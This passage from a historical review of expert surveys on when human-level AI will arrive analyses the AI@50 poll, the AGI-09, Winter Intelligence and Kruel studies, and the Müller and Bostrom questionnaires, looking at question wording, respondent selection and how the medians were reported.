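Goertzel and colleagues wrote that the poll broadly agreed with their own survey of people working on human-level AI. In their view, both showed that "significant numbers" of informed people thought such machines likely around the middle of the century, if not sooner. The AI@50 figures don't easily support this, since four out of five voters chose a date after 2056 or no date at all. They also wrote that a belief in human-level AI "just around the corner" was no longer a fringe belief. Nineteen percent of an audience like this one expected it by 2056, which gives that claim some support, but only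 if "around the corner" can mean 50 years.

### Who the voters were

Luke Muehlhauser, whose later study of AI forecasts supplied much of the evidence on the early polls, raised two doubts about the vote in a footnote to *When Will AI Be Created?*, his 2013 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The first was that many voters were "college students who were attending the conference" and not AI experts.

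The audience certainly included students, but "college students" is misleading for those DARPA paid for, who already had doctorates or were working towards them. The larger problem is that nobody knows who many of the other voters were. The programme names just over 40 speakers. Adding the 25 postdocs gives fewer than 70 people, so even if they all voted, more than 50 of the 123 votes came from others. That number is somewhat smaller if Moor's figure of "several dozen" young researchers is more accurate. Some of these other voters would have been Dartmouth professors from the advisory committee, which included computer scientists and at least one philosopher. The rest could have been anyone who came to listen. Goertzel and colleagues' term "handpicked" is therefore a fair description of most of the speakers, but not of everyone who voted.

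How much this matters depends on which figure one uses. The median expert probably did choose more than 50 years. For the median to be 50 years or less, more than half of the experts must have cast early votes. There were only 23 early votes, so this is impossible if the audience included more than 45 experts. With exactly 45 experts, all 23 early votes would have to have come from experts, and with 30, at least 16 would. Both numbers of experts are plausible for this audience, but in either case the experts would have had to be far more optimistic than everyone else in the room. The speakers' own predictions do not suggest that most of them expected success by 2056.

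The figure for "never" is much less certain. If 25 of the 123 voters were not experts, the share of experts who voted "never" could be anywhere from 26% (if all 25 non-experts voted "never") to 51% (if none did). With 50 non-experts, it could be anywhere from zero to 68%. People sometimes cite the poll as evidence that 41% of AI experts thought human-level AI impossible, but the counts are not enough to establish the experts' share.

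### What "never" may have meant

Muehlhauser also suggested that the poll's wording affected the results. He thought some voters took "every aspect of human intelligence" to include consciousness, and chose "never" because they had philosophical objections to machine consciousness. He suspected that far fewer would have chosen "never" if the organisers had asked when AI would replace people in almost all jobs.

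The questions about the brain, which Muehlhauser did not discuss, are some help here. The same audience answered them on the same day, and the results were quite different:

| Question | Votes | Within 50 years | Later | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulating every aspect of human intelligence | 123 | 19% | 41% | 41% |
| Understanding the brain's basic operations | 89 | 49% | 29% | 21% |
| Understanding the brain's architecture | 110 | 46% | 40% | 14% |

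Almost half the voters thought that within 50 years people would understand the brain well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought. Fewer than a fifth thought machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence by then. "Never" was also two to three times as common an answer to the question about machines. Some delay between understanding the brain and building the machine would be natural, but it would not explain this difference.

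Part of the difference could come from people who didn't answer every question. The question on basic operations got 34 fewer votes than the one on human intelligence. If all the missing voters believed that people would never understand the brain's basic operations, "never" would have had 53 of 123 votes, or 43%, and the difference would disappear. That assumption is extreme, and people might equally have skipped the question because they knew little about the brain, but with so many votes missing, the 21% deserves little weight.

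The question about architecture is better evidence, because only 13 votes are missing. Even if all 13 had been for "never", the total would be 28 out of 123, or 23%, still far below 41%. Assuming that nobody joined the voting between the two questions, at least 22 people gave a date for understanding the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought, but said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Fifty people gave the second answer, and of these at most 15 said "never" about the architecture and at most 13 skipped that question.

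Those 22 people's answers may have been consistent. Some may have thought that scientists would work out how the brain organises its control but never what its basic operations are. Others may have seen "human thought" as only one part of human intelligence. A voter who thought that machines would never match one particular human ability had to answer "never" to a question about *every* aspect, even if they thought machines could match all the others.

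Consciousness is one candidate for such an ability, and it came up among people connected with the conference. In *It's a no-brainer*, an article for The Independent about the anniversary, Bradbury (2006) explained McCarthy's term "human-level AI" as machines "that really have a mind". Brower told him that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue had won a "stupendous computational victory" but "doesn't have a mental state". These remarks date from after the vote, and the first is a journalist's explanation, so they show only that human-level AI and consciousness were easily conflated.

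The question's wording counts against Muehlhauser's reading, because the organisers asked whether machines could *simulate* intelligence. Someone who denies that a machine could ever be conscious can still accept that it could behave exactly as if it were. However, respondents had only a few seconds to answer on a keypad and may well have missed this distinction.

Emotion and imagination are as likely as consciousness to have been the reason people voted "never". Brower, who was 75, told Bradbury that at his age "you begin to think that your emotions are part of your intelligence". At the conference, More said that machines were very unlikely ever to match human imagination. Someone who voted "never" because they agreed with him would have understood the question as the organisers intended.

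An engineer might also have voted "never" for practical reasons. If machines can translate Arabic without working the way a human translator does, researchers may never have a reason to copy every aspect of a human mind, including its slips and prejudices. Such a voter could still expect machines to do almost every job within a few decades. This fits Muehlhauser's suspicion about a question on jobs. In Müller and Bostrom's later questionnaire about human professions, few respondents answered "never" at the 50% mark, which also fits, but they were different people, so their answers can't show how the AI@50 audience would have answered.

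Muehlhauser is probably right, then, that many of the 50 "never" votes were not predictions that machines would always be less capable than people. But rewording the question would have produced a median of 50 years or less only if at least 39 of those 50 voters had chosen an answer in that range. If they had divided like the other 73 voters, about 16 would have done so, raising the total for 50 years or less from 19% to 32%.

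The programme reproduced the 1955 conjecture, so everyone in the room could see where the poll's wording came from. At the workshop's fiftieth anniversary, two people in five apparently rejected the conjecture on which its organisers had proposed to proceed, or at least doubted that anyone would ever achieve what it described. Moor described what still united the field in much weaker terms, as a common vision that computers "can do intelligent tasks", and all 50 people who voted "never" could have agreed with that.

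### What the speakers expected

The five men from 1956 were as divided as the audience. Asked what AI would be like in 50 years, they gave these answers, according to Moor:

- McCarthy thought human-level AI likely by 2056 but not assured.
- Solomonoff thought that really smart machines were not far off, and worried more about the political misuse of powerful technology.
- Selfridge expected computers to plan more and to incorporate feelings by 2056, but not to reach human level.
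- More doubted that machines would ever match human imagination, and hoped that people would always dominate them.
- Minsky gave no date. He said that progress needed a few bright researchers with good ideas of their own, and complained that too many students were going into business or law.

Nobody knows whether these five voted, or how. If they had voted in line with their remarks, McCarthy would probably have chosen "between 26 and 50 years", Solomonoff something at least as early, Selfridge "more than 50 years" and More "never". Two of the four who took a position would have chosen 50 years or less, compared with one in five of the whole audience. Four people are far too few to show that the founders were more hopeful than their successors, but their remarks give no sign that younger attendees had made the result more optimistic.

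McCarthy thought that human-level AI was more likely than not by 2056, with a real chance that it would take longer. A vote for "between 26 and 50 years" would have recorded only the first half of that view. He also had a less demanding machine in mind than the one in the poll question. When Bradbury asked how people would know that human-level AI had arrived, McCarthy said that it would be able to answer the questions "we are interested in asking it", for example about the consequences of a personal or national policy. A machine could do that without feelings or imagination.

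The boldest forecast came from Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for his predictions about technology, in a talk titled "Why We Can Be Confident of Turing Test Capability Within a Quarter Century". In the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge holds written conversations with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Kurzweil was predicting that machines would be able to pass for human in conversation by about 2031. Moor wrote that many people at the conference disagreed.

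The vote on question 3 can't have been a reaction to Kurzweil's talk, because the three published votes date from Thursday and Dartmouth College scheduled the talk for late Friday afternoon. The 7% vote for 25 years or less doesn't measure support for his forecast either, since someone could have believed that a machine would hold a convincing conversation by 2031 and still have voted "never" on simulating every aspect of human intelligence. The disagreement that Moor noticed is better evidence of what people thought of Kurzweil's claim. The second day's 17 questions might have included one about it, but their results have not been published.

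Several speakers gave reasons for expecting slow progress. Moor told The Dartmouth that researchers had done "some of the hard stuff early", while some of the easy things had turned out to be almost impossible. He said people pick up so much background knowledge over a lifetime that they take it for granted, whereas a machine told that something is a stairway does not think about going up or down. McCarthy wrote that chess programs "do not know that they are chess programs". He similarly complained that the field's most successful programs did one task well but had no general common sense.

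McCarthy also told Bradbury that people were "not very good right now at understanding intelligence". Nearly all the voters agreed with him on this point. Only five of the 89 believed that they already understood the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought.

### Comparison with the 1972 poll

In 1972, about 58% of the computer scientists who answered Michie's main question expected a machine with adult human intelligence within 50 years. At AI@50 in 2006, 19% chose 50 years or less. If both figures measured the same thing, they would show a sharp fall in confidence over 34 years.

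The missing "never" option in 1972 does not explain the gap. Any such answers would appear among the late ones in Michie's graph, so the fair comparison counts the 2006 "never" votes as late too, which gives the 19%. Leaving those votes out raises the 2006 figure only to 32%. Even if everyone who skipped the question in 1972 would have said "never", the 1972 share would still be 52%.

The wording could explain a good deal more of the gap. Michie asked about "intelligence at adult human level", which a machine might reach overall while lacking some human traits, whereas the AI@50 audience had to consider every aspect. The brain questions show roughly how much a change of subject and wording could affect answers in 2006. The share of the same audience who chose 50 years or less rose from 19% on the machine question to 46% or 49% on the brain questions, not far below Michie's 52% to 58%. Understanding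 a brain is different from building a machine, so the 2006 audience might not have matched Michie's respondents if it had answered his question. Still, the brain results show that the 39-point gap between the two polls does not measure how far opinion moved.

The groups were different as well. Michie's respondents worked in machine intelligence or close to it, and may have included many of his own acquaintances, whereas the AI@50 votes came from a mixed audience. Researchers may well have become more cautious too, after watching several decades of confident predictions fail. In 2006, McCarthy told Bradbury that AI had been "a lot harder to develop than was anticipated". The best test would be to compare the same people's answers to both polls. McCarthy attended both AI@50 and Michie's 1972 meeting at Lake Como, where the participants received the questionnaire, but nobody has published his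 answers to either poll.

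## Small questionnaires and interviews, 2005 to 2012

In the years around the AI@50 poll, researchers and enthusiasts ran five other small studies of when machines would match people. In four of them, the median answer fell between 2030 and 2050. Most AI@50 voters did not expect machines to match people in that period.

In 2005, William Bainbridge surveyed 26 contributors to reports on "converging technologies", meaning the combination of nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. He asked them to predict when many possible applications would be achieved. The median answer was 2085 for when "the computing power and scientific knowledge will exist" to build machines functionally equivalent to the human brain. An actual machine might come later, since the knowledge could exist for years before anyone used it. AI Impacts' *Bainbridge Survey* notes that few of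 the contributors seem to have worked in AI. Those it gives as examples came from the National Science Foundation, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency and HP's laboratories.

In August 2007 Bruce Klein, a futurist at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), asked one question online: "When will AI surpass human-level intelligence?" He received 888 answers, about half of them for dates before 2050. AI Impacts' *Klein AGI Survey* describes the respondents only as "friends" of an unspecified kind, and Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) judged in *Machine Intelligence Survey* that AI optimists dominated the group. A random sample of 888 AI researchers would give percentages accurate to about three points, but Klein heard only from people he could reach who chose to answer, so ten times as many answers would have told him no more about AI researchers.

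### The AGI-09 study

The most detailed of the five studies took place in March 2009 at AGI-09, a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI) in Washington DC. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel gave 21 participants a standard questionnaire with individual follow-up questions, and reported the results in *How long until human-level AI?* (2011). They adapted their method from climate research, where interviewers had asked specialists to express their uncertainty about the effects of airborne particles.

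Eleven of the 21 respondents were academics, six of them PhD students. Another eight did research at independent organisations, information technology organisations or large corporations. The last two were an administrator at a non-profit organisation and a software patent attorney. Seventeen said they were actively doing AI research.

Baum and colleagues asked about four milestones: passing the Turing test, solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil (a child of about nine), doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize, and going beyond human level altogether. For each, the respondents gave a best estimate and the years by which they saw a 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% chance. Later summaries treat the best estimate as the 50% year. That seems right for everyone except one respondent, who, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, apparently meant something else by it. Sandberg and Bostrom list the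 medians for three of the milestones:

| Milestone | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-grade exam | 2020 | 2030 | 2075 |
| Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Nobel-quality research | 2020 | 2045 | 2100 |

The respondents' median estimates had machines passing a third-grade exam ten years before the Turing test, and doing Nobel-level research only five years after it. Children can hold a conversation years before they sit a third-grade exam, and almost none of them go on to win a Nobel Prize. If machines developed as children do, they would pass the Turing test first and do the research long after everything else.

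Goertzel and colleagues quote some of the reasons in their magazine article about the study. One respondent thought a machine might pass a third-grade exam through better language processing, without being as intelligent as a third-grader. Others thought the Turing test was harder than Nobel-level research, because a brilliant machine would still have to "fake a lot of human idiosyncrasies". One of them pointed out that human minds get bored, wander off the task and care about sexual attraction, none of which helps anyone do science.

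So these respondents thought of human-level AI as a collection of abilities that might arrive in almost any order, rather than as one stage in a fixed progression, and they disagreed about the order. They agreed only that superhuman intelligence would come last or at the same time as something else. The table follows the order of the three medians, and it's possible that few of the 21 respondents had exactly that order in mind.

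AI Impacts and others usually quote 2040, the Turing test figure, as the study's date for human-level AI, but choosing another milestone from the same survey could have given 2030 or 2045. The Turing test milestone was also open to interpretation. When some participants asked which version the researchers had in mind, the researchers told them to think of an hour-long conversation rather than a five-minute one, because a simple chatbot might use tricks to pass the shorter test. Participants who did not ask may have pictured the easier test.

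#### Would money help?

The respondents also estimated when the milestones would be reached if AGI research received an extra $100 billion a year. Some questionnaires said $1 billion because of a typing error. According to AI Impacts, the estimates changed by only a few years.

Many respondents thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few capable people, which money could not produce on demand. Several expected a large increase in funding to slow the work by turning scholars' attention to "making money and administration". Several also recalled well-funded projects that had followed a single approach and failed, such as Japan's Fifth Generation programme of the 1980s. They favoured modest grants for many groups taking different approaches. One respondent thought each generation of tools had to be built with the previous one and would need time to mature even in a crash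 programme.

Goertzel and colleagues consider this scepticism "very likely sincere", because the respondents stood to gain most from the money. That reasoning is fair for money in general, but these researchers worked in a small specialty with many competing approaches, and each had reason to fear that a single huge project would back a rival's approach. The answers also mix two sums that differ by a factor of a hundred, so they are better evidence of a general attitude than of what $100 billion would have done.

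The three researchers described expert judgements on such matters as highly uncertain, to be taken with "multiple grains of salt". The answers they collected were not anonymous, and Müller and Bostrom note that the response rate is unknown.

### The Winter Intelligence poll

On 16 January 2011, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, handed out an anonymous paper questionnaire at the institute's Winter Intelligence conference on machine intelligence. They got 35 responses, a response rate of about 41%.

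The form defined human-level machine intelligence as a machine that can "substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks", including tasks that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. Assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress, respondents wrote down the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of it:

| Chance | Earliest answer | Middle half of the answers | Median | Latest answer other than "never" |
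|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2015 | 2020 to 2030 | 2028 | 2080 |
| 50% | 2030 | 2040 to 2080 | 2050 | 3050 |
| 90% | 2050 | 2100 to 2250 | 2150 | 10,000 |

People could write "never" on the form if they believed the milestone would never be reached. Two of the 35 gave answers implying that it was impossible, and three more thought the chance would eventually pass 50% but never reach 90%. Sandberg and Bostrom do not make clear whether they counted such answers in the medians. Leaving out two answers would hardly change the median for the 50% mark. But five people gave no date for the 90% mark, so if the published median excludes them, the true median could be somewhat later than 2150.

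They also asked how likely IBM's Watson computer was to beat the human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in February, only weeks away. The median answer was 64.5%, and Watson won. One respondent had mistaken a training match for the real one and believed Watson had already won. One correct forecast about a quiz show is very little evidence of anyone's ability to predict when events decades away will happen.

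Sandberg and Bostrom described their survey as an informal poll of an "already self-selected group". They noted that it had few responses and a simple questionnaire, and that some visitors had come in groups and presumably thought alike. In a blog post signed Anders3 (2011), *When will we get our robot overlords?*, Sandberg added that the poll "doesn't prove anything in particular".

### Kruel's interviews

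The blogger Alexander Kruel emailed experts, explaining that he was not a journalist and wanted an "informal interview" for LessWrong, a community blog. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* counts 37 people, interviewed from 2011 to probably 2012, though *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020), an index of the interviews, gives 2013 as the end date. The interviewees included the early AI researcher Nils Nilsson, the mathematician Timothy Gowers and Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind. Muehlhauser finds it tempting to treat the series as a survey, since Kruel asked them all more or less the same questions within a short time.

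In the final version of his timing question, printed in LessWrong's *Interview series on risks from AI*, Kruel asked people to give the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI "roughly as good as humans" at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. He told them to assume favourable political and economic development and no catastrophe. Twenty of the 37 gave all three figures, and the medians were 2025, 2035 and 2070. The 2035 median is the earliest 50% date in any of these studies, except the one for the third-grade exam at AGI-09.

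It is also the least reliable. Kruel changed the wording over time, and had asked his first interviewees about "roughly human-level machine intelligence" in general, so the medians probably combine answers to different questions. The answers were not independent either. His email listed the people he had already interviewed, and recipients could look up their answers. Brandon Rohrer of Sandia National Laboratories, who described his own answers as "wild-ass guesses", told Kruel that he had enjoyed reading the earlier responses.

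Kruel also published some of the refusals, which the medians leave out. One expert considered speculation about AI a waste of time until someone like Newton or Einstein made a conceptual breakthrough. Another's firmest belief about the date was that nobody could usefully estimate it.

### Why the dates were earlier than at AI@50

| Study | Whose answers | Machine in the question | Probabilities? | Middle date |
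|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bainbridge, 2005 | 26 technology specialists | Functional equivalent of the human brain | No | 2085 |
| AI@50, 2006 | 123 audience members | Simulates every aspect of human intelligence | No | After 2056 |
| Klein, 2007 | 888 people online | Surpasses human-level intelligence | No | 2030 to 2050 |
| AGI-09, 2009 | 21 participants | Passes the Turing test | Yes | 2040 |
| Winter Intelligence, 2011 | 35 participants | Does virtually all cognitive tasks | Yes | 2050 |
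| Kruel, 2011–12 | 20 interviewees | Good at science, mathematics, engineering and programming | Yes | 2035 |

All three polls that used probabilities produced early dates, possibly because of the form of the question, but Klein's respondents also gave early dates without any probabilities. AI Impacts also points out that people who are simply asked for a date may still give the year by which they think the event is as likely as not.

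The Winter Intelligence poll allows a better check, because each respondent gave three dates. Suppose that the same people had faced the AI@50 ranges, in which "50 years" ran to 2056, and that each had ticked the range containing one of those dates. From the medians and quartiles, the result would have looked roughly like this:

| Date that each person used | Chose a date by 2056 | Chose "never" |
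|---|---|---|
| Year of a 10% chance | Three quarters or more | 6% |
| Year of a 50% chance | Half or more | 6% |
| Year of a 90% chance | A quarter at most | 14% |
| *Actual AI@50 vote* | *19%* | *41%* |

The form of the question could therefore produce a gap in the dates as large as the one observed only if the AI@50 voters ticked the year by which they were nearly certain, which would be a strange way to read a question about the *earliest* date. No reading would bring the share answering "never" close to 41%, so the form probably accounts for little of the difference.

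The milestone the organisers asked about matters more. At AGI-09, changing it from a school exam to Nobel-level research moved the same people's median by 15 years. Kruel's final question left out common sense and social skills, which could easily make his date earlier than Sandberg and Bostrom's. The AI@50 question, by contrast, required every aspect of human intelligence, including the quirks that some people at AGI-09 thought hardest to imitate and least worth imitating. The AI researcher Pat Hayes, one of Kruel's interviewees, rejected the idea of a "human-level" machine as meaningless because machines were already superhuman in some ways and subhuman in others. If it meant an accurate copy of a human being, he answered "never", mostly because nobody needs one.

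An even larger effect of this kind may have shaped the answers that the economist Robin Hanson got from about ten AI experts around 2012. He asked how far their own subfields had come towards human-level ability in the past 20 years, rather than asking about the future. About half of the answers were between 5% and 10% of the way. At 10% every 20 years, the whole distance would take 200 years. AI Impacts thinks this method may lead to later dates, though similar questions in a large 2016 survey did not seem, at first glance, to have the same result.

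The Winter Intelligence result is the hardest to explain by wording alone. Its definition set a demanding standard, "virtually all cognitive tasks", including creativity and social skills, yet only two of 35 people (6%) considered it impossible. Some AI@50 voters may have been thinking of consciousness or feelings, which a definition based on tasks leaves out, but a great many of them would have to have done so to account for the 41% at AI@50.

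The remaining possible explanation is who was asked. Klein's and Bainbridge's surveys are the easiest to compare, since neither used probabilities and both asked about a very capable machine. Klein's question was about surpassing human intelligence, if anything the harder milestone, yet his median was at least 35 years earlier than Bainbridge's. The main difference is that Klein asked the friends of an AGI enthusiast, while Bainbridge asked specialists who mostly worked on something else.

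AI Impacts gives two reasons to expect people who work on AGI to predict early dates. Those who think success is near are more likely to take up the work, and people generally underestimate how long their own projects will take. It adds that AGI researchers probably have the most relevant expertise, so their dates could be both biased and well informed. These studies don't show whether the bias or the expertise matters more.

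Profession is only part of the explanation, however. Of the 35 respondents at the Winter Intelligence conference, only eight gave their field as AI or robotics. Eight were in computer science or engineering, six were in philosophy, and the others were in subjects as varied as physics and literature. Sandberg wrote that the groups did not really differ in their answers. His report with Bostrom is less conclusive on timing, because it does not list the dates among the answers they compared between fields, and groups of six or eight would reveal only very large differences anyway. The respondents did share an interest in the subject, and on average they rated their earlier thinking about it as close to "minor research focus / sustained study". Many AI@50 voters had come to hear about the past and future of AI as a whole, and nobody knows how much thought they had given to human-level machines.

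Kruel's interviewees fit this pattern less well. Of the 27 who gave reasonably detailed forecasts, AI Impacts classes 10 as AGI researchers and 13 as other AI researchers, a more typical mix than at AGI-09. Yet their 50% date was earlier than the AGI-09 date for the Turing test. The easier question and the missing sceptics could both have contributed.

The main cause of the gap is therefore most likely who attended, followed by how the questions were worded. The two effects can't be separated more exactly because nobody asked the AI@50 question at an AGI conference or the Winter Intelligence question at AI@50.

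The four early dates are also weaker evidence than four separate polls would normally provide. Müller and Bostrom reported "significant overlap" between the people at AGI-09 and those Sandberg and Bostrom polled two years later. Sandberg suspected that people who answer such surveys share a "fairly similar mental model", but his own respondents disagreed about how human-level AI would come about. Of the 32 who answered a question on this, eight expected a close copy of the brain, 12 something inspired by it, and 12 something completely artificial. Their answers about what achievement would mean that human-level AI was at most five years away ranged from a machine with the intelligence of a mouse to victory in a formal debate.

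People who disagree this much about the route are at least as likely to have picked up similar dates from one another as to have calculated them separately. AI Impacts' *A summary of AI surveys* treats the agreement between polls as mostly a sign that people talk to each other and hear the same famous predictions. It also counts the agreement as some evidence of accuracy, because wildly different results would have shown that such surveys could not be accurate.

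## Invited questionnaires to several groups of experts, 2012 to 2016

The small polls of 2005 to 2012 each drew on one gathering or one circle of contacts. To reach a wider range of experts, Vincent Müller, who had attended AI@50, and Nick Bostrom, who had helped run the Winter Intelligence poll, sent the same short questionnaire to four groups with different attitudes to AI. Bostrom used the results in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, polled another set of experts to challenge those results.

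### The four groups

| Group | Who they were | When asked | Invited | Answers | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | Participants in "Philosophy and Theory of AI", a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki | November 2012 | 88 | 43 | 49% |
| AGI | Participants in two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence | December 2012 | 111 | 72 | 65% |
| EETN | Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | April 2013 | 250 | 26 | 10% |
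| TOP100 | The 100 most cited living authors in AI | May 2013 | 100 | 29 | 29% |
| Total | | | 549 | 170 | 31% |

Müller and Bostrom describe the PT-AI participants as mostly theorists who did no technical work and often distrusted claims of easy progress. The AGI participants, who favoured building general machines, mostly did technical work. The Greek association admits only published researchers. The organisers drew the last group from a Microsoft Academic Search citation ranking, replaced those who had died to keep the list at 100, and looked up the email addresses. This group was older than the average academic, and many of its members worked in the United States.

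Most people received a personal link, which kept uninvited people out and showed the organisers who had replied. Anyone who had not replied got a reminder after ten days and a last one ten days later. The organisers had only a mailing list for the Greek association, which may be one reason so few of its members answered. The invitation to the most cited authors asked them to respond "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided".

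Many of the respondents knew the organisers. Müller had organised the Thessaloniki conference, and the two men had organised one of the Oxford conferences and hosted the other. Participants in these conferences supplied 115 of the 170 answers. The total also counts some people twice, because anyone who belonged to two groups filled in one questionnaire that was counted in both. The paper does not report how many people were counted twice.

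### A new term, and trouble with "most professions"

Müller and Bostrom expected some experts to object to "human-level intelligence", and thought that words like "singularity" would associate the questionnaire with one camp. So they coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) and defined it in terms of performance in most human professions. Their invitation partly undermined this effort to sound neutral by telling people that the answers would appear in a book called *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*.

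The definition was ambiguous. In PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, one respondent asked whether a system built for a single profession would count. If so, the respondent thought the target might already have been reached, depending on whether "scientist" was one profession or hundreds. J. Mark Bishop took the definition to require mastery of most professions at the same time. He wrote that, on this reading, even someone who expected machines to match people in several separate professions might have to answer "never". Müller and Bostrom later conceded that they should have said whether they meant most kinds of profession or the professions in which most people work.

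Before asking for dates, they asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, partly to make people think about what the work would involve. Respondents could choose more than one. Cognitive science was the most common choice at 48%, and 40% chose artificial neural networks. The choices had no relevant correlation with the dates people gave.

Almost 18%, or about 30 respondents, ticked "no method will ever contribute to this aim", but only seven went on to say that the chance of HLMI would never reach 50%. At least 23 people therefore rejected every method but either gave a year for a 50% chance or left that question blank. The cognitive scientist Tom Ziemke commented that he wanted an option for people who merely doubted that the aim would ever be achieved. Without one, some doubters may have ticked the closest option.

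### Dates by group

Müller and Bostrom report these median years for HLMI:

| Group | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| EETN | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| TOP100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All answers | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The pooled date for an even chance, 2040, is the same as the AGI group's. The other three groups' medians are between 2048 and 2050. A combined median can't fall outside the range of the separate medians, so without the AGI group's 72 answers the pooled date would have been between 2048 and 2050, eight to ten years later. By the same reasoning, the 90% date would have been between 2075 and 2093. The 10% date would hardly have changed.

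Müller and Bostrom were more careful in their abstract, where they give "around 2040-2050" for the even chance. 2040 alone is a poor summary of the four groups because it gives the most weight to the group whose members were most likely to reply. Readers could use the individual answers to calculate the result under other weightings. The organisers announced that they were putting these answers online, but the results page at PT-AI now contains only a reference to the paper.

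AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, a widely available summary that cites Bostrom's book for its figures, mistakenly lists the medians of the most cited authors as 2022, 2040 and 2075. Those are the pooled medians, and the mistake hides the AGI group's influence. A reader would conclude that the field's leading authors had independently arrived at 2040, when their own median was 2050. Müller and Bostrom's paper prints 2050 in two places, and a calculation elsewhere in it works only with that figure.

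However, the AGI participants' medians were close to those of the most cited authors who replied, only two years earlier at the 10% mark and five years earlier at the 90% mark. In *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, Katja Grace (2014) found a bigger gap in a collection of public forecasts made since 2000, where the AGI researchers' dates looked like the more optimistic half of those from other AI researchers. She estimated that selecting optimists shifts forecasts by a few decades at most.

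#### The mean and the "never" answers

A few very late answers can explain why the mean year for an even chance, 2081, was so much later than the median, 2040. The mean left out "never" answers and included at most 163 responses. Changing one answer from 2040 to 3000 would raise the mean by about six years, so four such changes would produce more than half the gap.

Leaving out "never" has a larger effect at the 90% mark, where 28 people chose it. If everyone else gave a year, the published date of 2075 is the median of 142 answers. Counting "never" as later than any year would move the median to about 60% of the way through those answers. The new median would be 2075 or later, but the published figures don't show how much later.

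#### The same definition with other experts

Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, tested the suspicion that researchers outside AGI would be more cautious. Early in 2017 he gave the same definition of HLMI to 200 authors from two leading AI conferences and 101 robotics experts. The median year for an even chance of HLMI was 2061 among the AI authors and 2065 among the robotics experts. He also surveyed readers of a news website, whose median was 2039, almost the same as Müller and Bostrom's pooled figure.

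The 2012–13 respondents may still have known more than the public. The fairest comparison for Walsh's AI researchers is with the most cited authors, which reduces the gap at the 50% mark from 21 years to 11 but leaves a gap of 39 years at the 90% mark. The form of the survey may explain some of the remaining difference. Walsh offered a short list of dates, ending with "after 2100" and "never", and only after respondents had judged whether 70 occupations were at risk of automation. Thinking about particular jobs first may have made people more cautious.

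### From HLMI to superintelligence

The next question told respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point. Müller and Bostrom then asked how likely it was that, within two years and within 30 years of that point, there would be machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". They call this superintelligence. The median answers were:

| Group | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
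|---|---|---|
| AGI | 15% | 90% |
| PT-AI | 10% | 60% |
| EETN | 5% | 55% |
| TOP100 | 5% | 50% |
| All answers | 10% | 75% |

All four groups thought a jump within two years unlikely. They disagreed about the 30-year period, where the AGI group affected the total even more than it had affected the dates. Without that group, the pooled figure would have been between 50% and 60%. The paper's abstract states that experts "expect" superintelligence less than 30 years after HLMI. That describes the AGI participants well, but the median among the most cited authors was no higher than 50%.

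These answers are also harder to interpret than the dates. Ziemke objected that the question forced people who did not believe in HLMI to assume it, and wondered what their answers could then mean. One sceptic might enter 0% as a protest, while another might enter 90%, reasoning that any world in which HLMI was possible would be so unlike ours that superintelligence could easily follow.

### Dreyfus's refusal and the people who did not answer

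Hubert Dreyfus was in the PT-AI group because he had been a keynote speaker at the 2011 conference. He refused to answer a "biased questionnaire", and told Müller and Bostrom that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided and showed "no understanding of the failure of all work in AI". He considered even writing such a questionnaire biased and a waste of time.

Dreyfus could have expressed his opinion in the date question by ticking "never" at all three probabilities. His complaint still has force, because the organisers left "never" answers out of the medians. If he and any number of people who agreed with him had answered this way, the published dates would not have changed, and only the separate count of "never" answers would have risen. The later questions, including one on whether the effects would be good or bad for humanity, required him to assume that he was wrong.

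Some people who shared Dreyfus's doubts did take part. Bishop cited him in a comment and suspected that the sample was too optimistic. An anonymous respondent wrote that AI would go "nowhere worthy" until researchers took Dreyfus's objections into account.

Müller and Bostrom later pressed 28 randomly selected non-respondents for an answer, 11 from PT-AI and 17 from the group of most cited authors. They left out the AGI group because it already seemed biased towards early dates, and the Greek association because they could not tell which of its members had replied. One person from PT-AI and two of the most cited authors answered.

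The two authors expected HLMI much sooner than their colleagues. On average, they gave it an even chance by 2025, which was 25 years before their group's median. The PT-AI participant's date was earlier than that group's mean but decades later than its median, which better represents the typical respondent.

The two authors' early dates are weak evidence of what the other silent authors expected. If two-thirds of the silent authors expected a later date than their group's median, two picked at random would still both give earlier dates one time in nine. These two were also self-selected, because 15 of the 17 authors approached ignored the personal request as well.

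### Etzioni's poll of AAAI fellows

In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent an anonymous survey to 193 of its fellows on Etzioni's behalf. Fellows are researchers the association has honoured for contributions to the field, usually over at least ten years. Eighty replied, a response rate of 41%. According to Walsh, the respondents included Geoffrey Hinton, Rodney Brooks and Peter Norvig, who had all spoken at AI@50.

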